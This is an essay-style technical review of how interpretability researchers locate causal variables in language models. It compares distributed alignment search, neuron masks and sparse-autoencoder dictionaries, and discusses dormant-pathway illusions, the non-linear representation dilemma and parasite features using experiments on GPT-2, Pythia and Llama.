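# Restricting causal searches in language models to learned feature dictionaries

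## Searching a language model for the place where it stores a variable

Causal variable localization is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps a language model takes to do a task. They pick one quantity from those steps, such as the country a city is in, and look for the part of the model's internal state that stores it. They call this quantity a causal variable because they hypothesize that the model also uses it to reach its answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, argue that a faithful match between a simple algorithm and a network can provide guarantees about how the network will behave.

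Suppose a search identifies part of a model's eighth layer as the place where the model stores "the country of a city". Whether to believe this depends on what the search could choose from and on the test for success. A search with enough freedom can select a component that passes the test for a variable even though the model never uses the component that way. To reduce this risk, researchers have proposed restricting the search to a list of features that a separate network learned beforehand, without labels.

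### Activations and interchange interventions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers outputs one vector per token, called an activation. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 coordinates, which this report calls neurons. After the model reads the word "Paris", the activations at that token contain a lot of information about the city, including its country, continent and language. The model usually represents a concept using many neurons, each of which usually helps represent other concepts too.

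A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, may well be able to read off the country. That would show only a correlation, since the model might never use the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and observe the output. Their standard tool is the interchange intervention, or activation patching, in which they run the model on a base input while setting part of an activation to the value it has on a source input.

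*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) uses an example that shows the steps. The base prompt asks which country Paris is in, and the model would normally answer "France". The source prompt mentions Tokyo. The researcher runs the source prompt and saves the activation at the token "Tokyo" in one layer. The researcher then runs the base prompt up to the same layer, takes the part of the activation at the token "Paris" that supposedly holds the country, overwrites it with its value from the Tokyo run, and lets the model finish. If that part does hold the country, the answer should now be "Japan". The researcher repeats the swap on a prompt that asks which continent Paris is in, where the answer should still be "Europe".

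The researcher asks about the continent to check whether the swap changed only the country. Overwriting the whole activation would make the model treat Paris as Tokyo in every respect and answer both "Japan" and "Asia". An answer of "Japan" by itself therefore shows only that the swapped part includes the country.

It also matters that the new value comes from a real source prompt. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most conceivable edits would set a representation to values that no input ever produces, and the model's response to them would reveal little about how it ordinarily works. The interchange intervention avoids this problem for the part it swaps, but not entirely for the activation as a whole. A city's country determines its continent, so no sentence about a real city should put the model in a state that combines Japan with Europe, yet a successful swap creates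 that state.

To score many such swaps, researchers write the hypothesis down as a small algorithm. The one that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use for cities has a variable for each attribute (country, continent, language), a variable for which attribute the prompt asks about, and an output that looks up the matching value. Intervening on this algorithm is trivial: set its country variable to Japan and read off the result. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

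$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{F\leftarrow F(s)}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, $M$ is the language model, $F$ is the part of the activation under test, $H$ is the algorithm and $X$ is the causal variable. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Huang and colleagues split the measure in two for their RAVEL dataset, which covers 3,552 cities as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. Their Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to the source's value, and their Iso score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. They average the two. An average near one half is low, because in principle a method can reach it without locating anything. Swapping everything should score well on Cause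 and badly on Iso, and swapping nothing should do the opposite.

These experiments can be small. Chaudhary and Geiger kept only cities that GPT-2 small could place in the right country and continent, and whose names fit in one token. That left 40 cities, which gave 1,600 swaps aimed at the country and 1,600 aimed at the continent, with 70 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. Researchers routinely leave out items the model gets wrong, because a failed swap on a city it cannot place would be impossible to interpret. They also have to choose which layer and token to search. In GPT-2 small, even the best search at the city's token does worse after layer 7. Chaudhary and Geiger attribute this to the information having moved away from that token by then.

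### Learning the directions

A set of neurons is often the wrong part to swap, even though it is the obvious choice. Geiger and colleagues show why with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the pair by 20 degrees, which gives $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$. The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct in all four cases.

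We can test whether the neuron $h_1$ stores the first input by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should turn the answer to "true". Swapping $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the answer stays "false". But if we undo the rotation before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly the first input. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true". The network therefore stores the first input in a direction that runs across both neurons.

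Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent. Write $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the activation on the base and source inputs, $R$ for an orthogonal matrix (a rotation), and $P_k$ for the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The swapped activation is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I-P_k)\,R\,h_b + P_k\,R\,h_s\big]$$

In words: rotate both activations, take the first $k$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotate back. The model then continues from $h'$. Training adjusts $R$ so as to lower the loss

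$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathrm{CE}\big(M_{h\leftarrow h'}(b),\,y\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, and $y$ is the counterfactual answer, the one the algorithm predicts after the swap ("Japan" for the country question, "Europe" for the continent question). The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. The researcher chooses $k$, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns how many coordinates to swap.

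Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether the objects in one pair have the same relation, equal or unequal, as the objects in another. DAS located variables for the two equality relations with an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent.

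Two other experiments in the same paper bear more directly on whether to believe a result. One used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS again reached 100 per cent, this time for a variable recording whether one of the differing words entails the other (as "dog" entails "mammal"). But when the researchers searched within the directions they had found, they could separate them almost perfectly into representations of the identity of each word. DAS had therefore scored perfectly for a variable describing the relation between the words, even though the model stored the two words themselves in those directions.

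They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance. In small networks the search could not raise interchange accuracy. As they widened the hidden layer to many times the 16 dimensions of the input, accuracy rose. Geiger and colleagues treat the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The wide networks seem to me a reason for more caution than that

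 reading suggests, since no training had put an equality variable there for the search to find.

Part of the explanation is that DAS has so many numbers it can adjust. For city attributes, Mueller and colleagues let it use an eighth of the activation's dimensions. The activation has 4,096 dimensions, so DAS can adjust 512 directions of 4,096 numbers each, about two million in total.

### Choosing from a fixed basis

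Mask selection leaves the coordinates as they are and learns only which of them to swap. (The papers call it differential or desiderata-based binary masking, DBM.) Each unit of the basis gets one adjustable number, and these numbers form a vector $m$. If $u_b$ and $u_s$ are the values of the units on the base and source inputs, the swapped values are

$$u' = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\odot u_b + \sigma(m/T)\odot u_s$$

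where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A unit with weight 0 keeps its base value and a unit with weight 1 takes its source value. Early in training most units are a blend of the two, which gives gradient descent something to work with. The temperature $T$ then falls, in the experiments of Mueller and colleagues from 1.0 towards 0.01, and this pushes each weight to one end or the other. The loss is the same cross-entropy on counterfactual answers that DAS uses. Huang and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the mask, so that the search swaps few units.

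A search over the neurons of a 4,096-coordinate activation adjusts 4,096 numbers, each of which ends up as a yes or a no for swapping one neuron. Such a simple search can fail, as it does in the two-neuron network above. A mask there can swap $h_1$, $h_2$, both or neither, and none of these four choices passes every test for the first input.

The two methods differ in their alignment map, which transforms an activation into the coordinates where the search looks for the variable. For a mask over neurons, the map leaves the activation unchanged, and for DAS it is the learned rotation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory behind these interventions, defines the swap with a bijective map, one that can always be inverted to recover the original activation exactly, as a rotation can.

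### Learning a dictionary without labels

A dictionary gives researchers a third basis to search, besides the model's own neurons and a rotation fitted for the purpose. The motivation is a conjecture about how models represent concepts. In its strong form, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states it, any activation is a sum of a few directions, each standing for one concept. There may be many more concepts than coordinates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain how a model could represent them all by assigning concepts to directions that are not quite at right angles, which researchers call superposition. The resulting interference does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

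If that is right, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a vector of coefficients $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

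ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, the unit of the dictionary. The encoder determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the latent writes. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more latents than the activation has coordinates. Huang and colleagues trained 16,384 latents on the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 2 7B, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B.

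With so many latents, an autoencoder could reproduce its input in countless uninformative ways, so the loss also charges for every coefficient in use:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the coefficients, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Because this penalty depends on the size of the coefficients as well as their number, it tends to shrink them and make the reconstruction less accurate. Later designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest coefficients. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. Its training penalizes only the number of active latents.

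Cunningham and colleagues examined one latent that fired only on apostrophes, and removing it from the activation mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". Results like this make the method attractive. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a dictionary of a given size, more sparsity generally means a less faithful reconstruction. Some part of the activation, the error term $x-\hat{x}$, always stays unexplained. Some latents may also contribute nothing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.

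### Restricting the search to latents

DAS is fully supervised. It learns directions for a chosen variable from examples labelled with the answers that the variable should produce. A sparse autoencoder is unsupervised. It trains without labels for countries or any other variable, and aims to break down the activations completely, whatever they contain. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who steer or probe a model specify a concept beforehand, whereas those who use a dictionary must identify its concepts after it has been learned.

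To look for the country variable in a dictionary, a researcher still has to select latents, which requires labels. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute and kept the latents that the classifier gave weight to. Chaudhary and Geiger ran mask selection over the latents, using the same counterfactual answers that DAS trains on. This second procedure, the one at issue here, supervises the choice among latents but leaves the latents unchanged.

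The dictionary was trained only to reproduce activations from ordinary text, and it was fixed before the search for a country variable began. The mask can combine the dictionary's latents but cannot change their directions. The hope is that this makes it hard to build a direction that happens to produce "Japan" and "Europe" when swapped but plays no part in how the model processes real sentences.

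Restricting the search to a learned feature dictionary is meant to prevent spurious findings, in which a component is reported to carry a causal variable even though the model does not use the component that way on natural inputs. Critics of DAS hold that its swaps can produce such findings by activating dormant pathways, which do nothing in a normal run. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends *Finding Alignments*, arguing that the supposed illusions are discoveries about distributed representations and that the critics' definition also condemns explanations anyone would want to keep.

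A search restricted to a dictionary can still produce spurious findings, because the dictionary supplies so many candidates. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that among thousands of latents, many will appear to track any given target by chance alone. An intervention is a stricter test than a correlation, but a mask over 16,384 latents has more entries to adjust than a mask over 4,096 neurons, and a small set of cities provides few examples that could expose a spurious fit.

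A search can also make the opposite error and miss a variable that the model uses. A dictionary can cause this where a rotation would not, because the mask cannot select anything left in the dictionary's reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues caution that the dictionary's alignment map is not invertible unless the reconstruction is perfect. The outcome also depends on the dictionary's training. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found no level of sparsity that was best for every task, and two of its measures of how cleanly latents separate concepts gave better scores to dictionaries with far more active latents than researchers normally allow.

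Failure to find a variable is hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition and got poor results with every method they tried. They could not tell whether the models lack this variable or store it in a form that no set of directions captures. Success is also hard to interpret. DAS has mostly scored higher than masks over latents in benchmark comparisons, which may mean that dictionaries lack directions the model uses, or that DAS builds directions the model does not use.

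## How a free search over directions finds variables the model does not use

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how DAS can build a direction that the model does not use. An example with two coordinates is enough to show how this happens.

### Two useless coordinates and their diagonal

Suppose part of an activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. The coordinate $x$ is −1 on the base input and +1 on the source input, so it tracks the variable the researcher is looking for, but no later part of the model uses it. The coordinate $y$ is 0 on every natural input, but later layers respond to changes in it, and raising it to 1 would switch the model to the source's answer. Makelov and colleagues call $x$ causally disconnected and $y$ dormant. The model does the task without using either coordinate.

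A search over these two neurons would correctly find nothing. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). Swapping $x$ changes a value that the rest of the model does not use, and swapping $y$ replaces 0 with 0. Swapping both gives (1, 0), which also leaves the answer unchanged.

DAS can choose other directions. When it swaps a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, the new activation is

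$$h' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

The swap measures how far apart the two activations are along $v$ and moves the base activation by that distance along $v$. Take the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The base has the value $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along it and the source has $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the distance is $\sqrt{2}$ and

$$h' = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1) = (0,1)$$

Patching along the diagonal moves the dormant coordinate $y$ from 0 to 1, and the model gives the source's answer. This happens because the patch adds half of the difference in $x$ to $y$, and the model's output depends on $y$ but not on $x$.

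Gradient descent can easily find this direction. If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the $x$ axis, the swap sets $y$ to $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$. This value is 0 when $v$ lies along either axis, rises as soon as $v$ tilts away from that axis, and peaks at 45 degrees.

Makelov and colleagues also built a complete network in which the false direction does as well as the true one. It takes a number $t$, computes three hidden units $h_1 = t$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = t$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $t$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping $h_3$ makes the network output 5, as it should. Swapping the component along the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 4 + 1 = 5. Interchange accuracy would be 100 per cent for both directions, although $h_1$ has no connection to the output and $h_2$ is always 0 in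 a normal run.

### Dormant pathways in GPT-2

A real language model contains many such pairs of directions. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. The layer outputs described earlier are values of this vector. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 coordinates. The MLP expands them to 3,072 hidden values, which an output matrix then maps back to 768. As a result, at least 2,304 independent directions in this hidden space have no effect on the MLP's output. Together, the directions with no effect form the null space of the output matrix.

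The hidden values vary with what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, and some of this variation lies in the null space of the output matrix, which provides a disconnected direction. A dormant direction exists because the output matrix has full rank, so for any given vector, including one that a later component responds to, some combination of hidden values will write it to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a false direction in almost any MLP between a component that writes a variable and a component that reads it, even when the MLP plays no part in the task.

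Makelov and colleagues tested this on a task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence saying that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to somebody, GPT-2 small correctly supplies the missing name, "Mary". An earlier analysis of the model found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The same analysis found that the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the two groups, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this MLP anyway, looking for one direction that stores the order of the names. They swapped activations between pairs of sentences that differed only in this order, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John".

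The model's preference for the right name is the difference between the two names' raw scores, or logits. The main measure is the share of this preference that the swap removes. At 100 per cent, the swap cancels the preference on average, and above that it tends to reverse the preference. Interchange accuracy here is the share of swaps after which the model predicts the wrong name.

| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Interchange accuracy |
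|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping along one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, yet swapping the whole MLP, which includes that direction, made the preference slightly stronger. The same thing happens in the two-coordinate example, where swapping along the diagonal changes the output but swapping both coordinates does not. Removing the part of the direction that lies in the null space eliminated most of the effect, although that part cannot influence the output by itself. The null-space part had a length of 0.65 and the remainder 0.75,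 close to the 0.71 that each would have in a perfect diagonal.

Testing on new data does not reveal the error. The direction also worked on test sentences whose names, objects, places and template did not occur in training. A dormant pathway differs in this way from ordinary overfitting, which the researchers also saw when they trained DAS on sentences with only two names.

The MLP's own weights were unimportant. Makelov and colleagues sampled random weights for the layer, scaled so that its outputs had the usual size, and trained DAS on the random layer's hidden values. They then added to the real layer's output only the change that the swap caused in the random layer's output. The direction they found removed even more of the preference than the original had. Training had not put any information about name order into the random weights, so the success must come from the layer's position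 in the model.

Allowing more directions did not help either. With 100 directions in the MLP, DAS removed 62 per cent of the preference. When the researchers split each direction into its null-space part and the rest, and swapped both parts in full, the figure fell to 17 per cent.

DAS does not always fail like this, as the lower half of the table shows. The direction it found in the residual stream kept almost all of its effect after the part that the name-copying heads ignore was removed. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Only the heads in layers 7 and 8 made contributions along the DAS direction that depended on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because everything the model has computed at a token must pass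 through it. An earlier component therefore cannot bypass the intervention to influence later ones.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues also tested factual recall. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), the conference version of their work, uses 40 pairs of facts covering 8 relations, all of which GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls correctly. For each pair, they used DAS to find one direction in an MLP along which swapping activations would change the answer, for example by making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These swaps often worked, but the effect disappeared without the null-space part of the direction, and swapping the whole MLP did almost nothing. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part and only about 0.4 with the rest, so most of the difference that the swap transferred was variation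 that does not affect the MLP's output.

This also helps to explain why ROME, a method for editing facts, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as other researchers had found. ROME changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues proved that for any swap along one direction in an MLP, there is a rank-one edit that changes the layer's output at that token in the same way. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they also closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. Removing that direction's null-space part cut the intervention's success score, which is 1 when the model becomes certain of the new answer, to below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

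### What counts as using a direction

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, written by several of the researchers who developed DAS, accepts that the swaps work in the way described but argues that nothing is wrong with a direction that lies partly in a null space. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary from input to input, and later weights determine which directions the model ignores. These two sets of directions have no reason to be at right angles, so a genuine representation will usually have some part that the next layer ignores. A test that penalizes directions for having such a part will therefore reject genuine ones too.

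Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the three-unit network. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), includes a part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Subtracting that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, they calculate that swapping only this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This is 20 per cent of the full effect, so by the critics' own test, $h_3$ would count as an illusion.

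That figure depends on how one does the swap. The calculation uses the remainder at its own length, which is less than 1. Makelov and colleagues first stretch the remainder to length 1, then swap everything along its direction. The hidden units then go from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, and $h_3$ passes, but so does the false diagonal. The network has a single output, so only one direction among its hidden units matters, and subtracting the ignored part from either candidate leaves that direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two candidates in this example, so the example supports neither side. In the MLP of GPT-2 small, up to 768 dimensions affect the output, so the test has more to distinguish.

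In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. GPT-2 gets the task right 91.6 per cent of the time, so an interchange accuracy of 4.2 per cent looked to them like a search that failed to find anything. They had seen values around 85 per cent in a larger model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues answer that the model spreads the signal over several components, with four heads writing it and three mainly reading it. A single component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer alone, and three of them together would change it. This is a fair reason to report the change in preference as well as accuracy. But the experiment on name order still does not show DAS reaching a high accuracy through a dormant pathway. The experiment on facts comes closer, because the model's answers often changed.

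It is harder to say what it means for the model not to use the diagonal. The activation with coordinates $x$ and $y$ can also be described by its positions along the two diagonals, $a = (x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $y = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. On natural inputs $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so $y$ stays at 0. One could therefore say that the model has two directions that both carry the variable and both affect the output, with effects that cancel exactly. The swap changes $a$ but not $b$, so the effects no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that this description is mathematically as good as theirs. For the three-unit network, they also show that rotating the hidden units makes the false direction carry the signal.

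They reject it in real models on empirical grounds. The false directions appear even when the MLP's weights are random. They argue that such directions should also exist in nearly every MLP between a writer and a reader, and it would be strange if all of these layers contained pairs of strong signals that cancelled almost perfectly. They also object that describing the MLP's direction as the true carrier would mean mixing MLP activations with those of the residual stream, although other research suggests that MLPs and attention heads do different jobs. I think the random-weight result is the most persuasive, because it shows that the search would have succeeded whatever the layer computed.

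The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who led the original work on DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the criticism. The conference version attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to swapping directions rather than to the method itself, and suggests that the effect is strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. Researchers agree that a swap can change the output through a route that is inactive on natural inputs, but they still disagree about whether this makes the direction a false explanation or a true but incomplete one. They have no agreed definition of a correct explanation that would settle this.

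### Maps that fit any network

DAS uses only rotations, which assumes that the model stores each variable along straight directions. Growing evidence indicates that models store some information in curved or other non-linear forms, which a rotation would miss. The obvious remedy is a more flexible alignment map, such as an invertible neural network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this remedy is too permissive. If the map may be any invertible function, it can align any network with any algorithm under mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output results from some activation. Their definition of a match also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes.

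These conditions suffice because every input leaves a distinct activation, so a flexible enough map can distinguish which base and which source it has received. The swap then produces a combination of coordinates that neither input had by itself. The inverse map can send this combination to an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map is a lookup table of correct answers, and the network only has to output them.

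Sutter and colleagues confirmed this experimentally by training non-linear maps on Pythia language models, using the same task of choosing between two names. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. On the equality task from the original DAS work, rotations had matched the algorithm more easily in the first layer than in later ones, but this difference vanished with more powerful maps. Interchange accuracy on that task exceeded 80 per cent in randomly initialized networks.

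Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A search limited to rotations may miss variables that the model stores in other forms, but a search with unlimited maps always succeeds, so its success is not evidence about the model. More complex maps score higher, and there is no principled rule for how much gain in accuracy justifies the added complexity. They also found that as a Pythia model trained, the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler. The complexity of the simplest successful map may therefore be informative about the model even when success alone is not.

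### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps are not safe, a question the theorem about unlimited maps leaves open. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. Moving along a steering direction changes the output predictably, for instance from "is" to "are". If a search combines the two, the property seems to control the output, and the paper calls the result a parasite feature.

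Parasite features work on the same principle as dormant pathways, but the directions they combine are much more common. The discriminative direction can lie outside the null space and carry information that the model uses for something else, as it uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction need not be dormant, since the model may use it all the time in response to other properties of the input. After the swap, the activation may even lie in a region that other natural inputs reach but these inputs do not. The defence that null spaces are harmless therefore does not cover parasite features. Sutter and colleagues regard the dormant-pathway illusion as a special case of them.

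Linear maps that need not be rotations make the join easier. With any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the activation to

$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w$$

where $r$ is the direction along which the map reads the difference between source and base, and $w$ is the direction along which it writes the change. In a rotation $r$ and $w$ are the same vector. That is why the diagonal could move $y$ only from 0 to 1 in the earlier example. A general linear map can read along $x$ alone, with $r = (1,0)$, and write along $w = (1,\lambda)$ for any number $\lambda$. The swap then takes (−1, 0) to (1, 2λ). It can push $y$ as far as it likes.

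The theorem states when such a map is certain to exist for a variable with two values:

- The model has a steering direction. Beyond a threshold on one side it always gives one output, and beyond a threshold on the other side it always gives the other.
- It has a discriminative direction that separates the two classes of inputs by a clear margin.
- The two directions are not the same, and inputs of the same class lie close together along the discriminative direction compared with their distance from the steering thresholds.

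The last condition is needed because $\lambda$ must meet two requirements. A swap between classes must push the activation across a threshold from wherever it starts, which requires a large $\lambda$. A swap within a class should leave the output unchanged, but $\lambda$ also multiplies the small differences within a class, so it cannot be too large. When the classes are tight and far apart, some value of $\lambda$ meets both requirements, and interchange accuracy is perfect. None of the conditions requires the model itself to connect the property to the output.

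Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify the change, so the classes must already be far apart. Each class's distance from the midpoint between the classes must exceed the sum of the threshold and the most extreme input's distance along the steering direction. Inputs of the same class must also differ little along both directions.

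In their experiments, they used a slight extension of ordinary DAS. It first rotates the whole activation, as DAS does, then applies an invertible linear transformation to only two of the new coordinates. The swap replaces one of these two. They ran the experiments on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as less prone to illusions.

#### Gender and the number of the verb

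For one experiment, the researchers chose a rule that no competent model of English would follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". They used Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters and handles real gender and number agreement well. They trained the map on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 others.

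The search succeeded in many layers of the model, where swapping the supposed variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs much more likely. Plain rotations had a smaller and less consistent effect. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5b. In GPT-2 medium, however, plain rotations did as well as the richer map. In its best layer, each made the intended verb form roughly 12 times more likely relative to the other form. Sutter and colleagues do not settle why, but they mention the possibility that rotations find parasite features in that model, in which case ordinary DAS would have the same problem.

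To see what the search had built, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane it had found and recorded the output at each point. The sentences separated by gender along one diagonal of the plane, and the verb changed from singular to plural along the perpendicular diagonal. They repeated this for real agreement, where a plural subject takes a plural verb. In that case, the sentences already lay in the region that produced their output, and the direction that separated them lined up with the one that changed the verb.

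#### Carrying the one

Nobody would propose that gender determines whether a verb is singular or plural, so that result does little harm by itself. The researchers' other main example is the "carry the one" variable that Mueller and colleagues looked for in two-digit addition. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might record whether the units digits sum to more than 9 and, if they do, add 1 to the tens digit.

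Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the richer map succeeded. For example, if the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which does not, a successful swap should make the model answer 81. After training on 34,400 pairs, swaps at layer 20 reliably produced the expected answers on held-out problems. By the usual standard, a researcher would report that Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry at that layer.

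Three checks count against that conclusion. In the plane that the map had found, the direction separating problems with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, as in the gender example. The researchers then removed the whole plane from the activation, and the model still answered 98.8 per cent of the addition problems correctly, compared with 99.1 per cent normally and an average of 99.12 per cent after they removed random planes. The drop is somewhat larger than for random planes, but it is tiny for a variable that about half of all such sums would need. The researchers note that other components may make up for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

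I think the remaining check is the most telling. A carry should change the answer by exactly 10. Sutter and colleagues trained new maps to make the same swap change it by 1, 2, and so on up to 9. These variables are nonsense, yet the swap worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time for each. The search could connect the carry to almost any change in the answer, so its success with 10 is weak evidence of how the model adds.

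The carry is still a less clear case than gender. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a join between causally independent directions, but admit that independence is hard to define in a neural network. They consider it sufficient that either the two directions stand for unrelated things in the training data, as gender and verb number do, or moving along the discriminative direction has no effect on where the output changes. A carry and a change of 10 in the sum are related, so the conclusion about the carry depends on the geometry and the checks above. That conclusion applies only to the plane they found, and Llama-3.1-8B may well represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps in a non-linear form.

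### Different senses of "spurious"

Researchers use "spurious" for findings that go wrong in different ways, and a check that catches one error can miss another.

A direction may control the output even though the model does not use it on natural inputs, as with the direction in the MLP of layer 8. Swapping the whole component, or removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore, can reveal this.

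A search may also combine directions that are unrelated in the model, though the model may use each one regularly. Removing the parts that later layers ignore may not help, because those layers may read both directions. Searching for a variable that is certainly absent, such as a carry that adds 7, is a more informative test. If the search finds that variable just as easily, then finding a plausible one is only weak evidence that the model uses it.

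Finally, an alignment map may be flexible enough to fit any network. The fault is then in the map rather than in a particular direction, and running the same search on a model with random weights should expose it. A search that passes this check can still make the other errors. In the original DAS experiments, the search found no useful rotation in small networks with random weights, but a trained model contains many more directions that separate inputs or steer outputs, and a rotation might still combine two of them.

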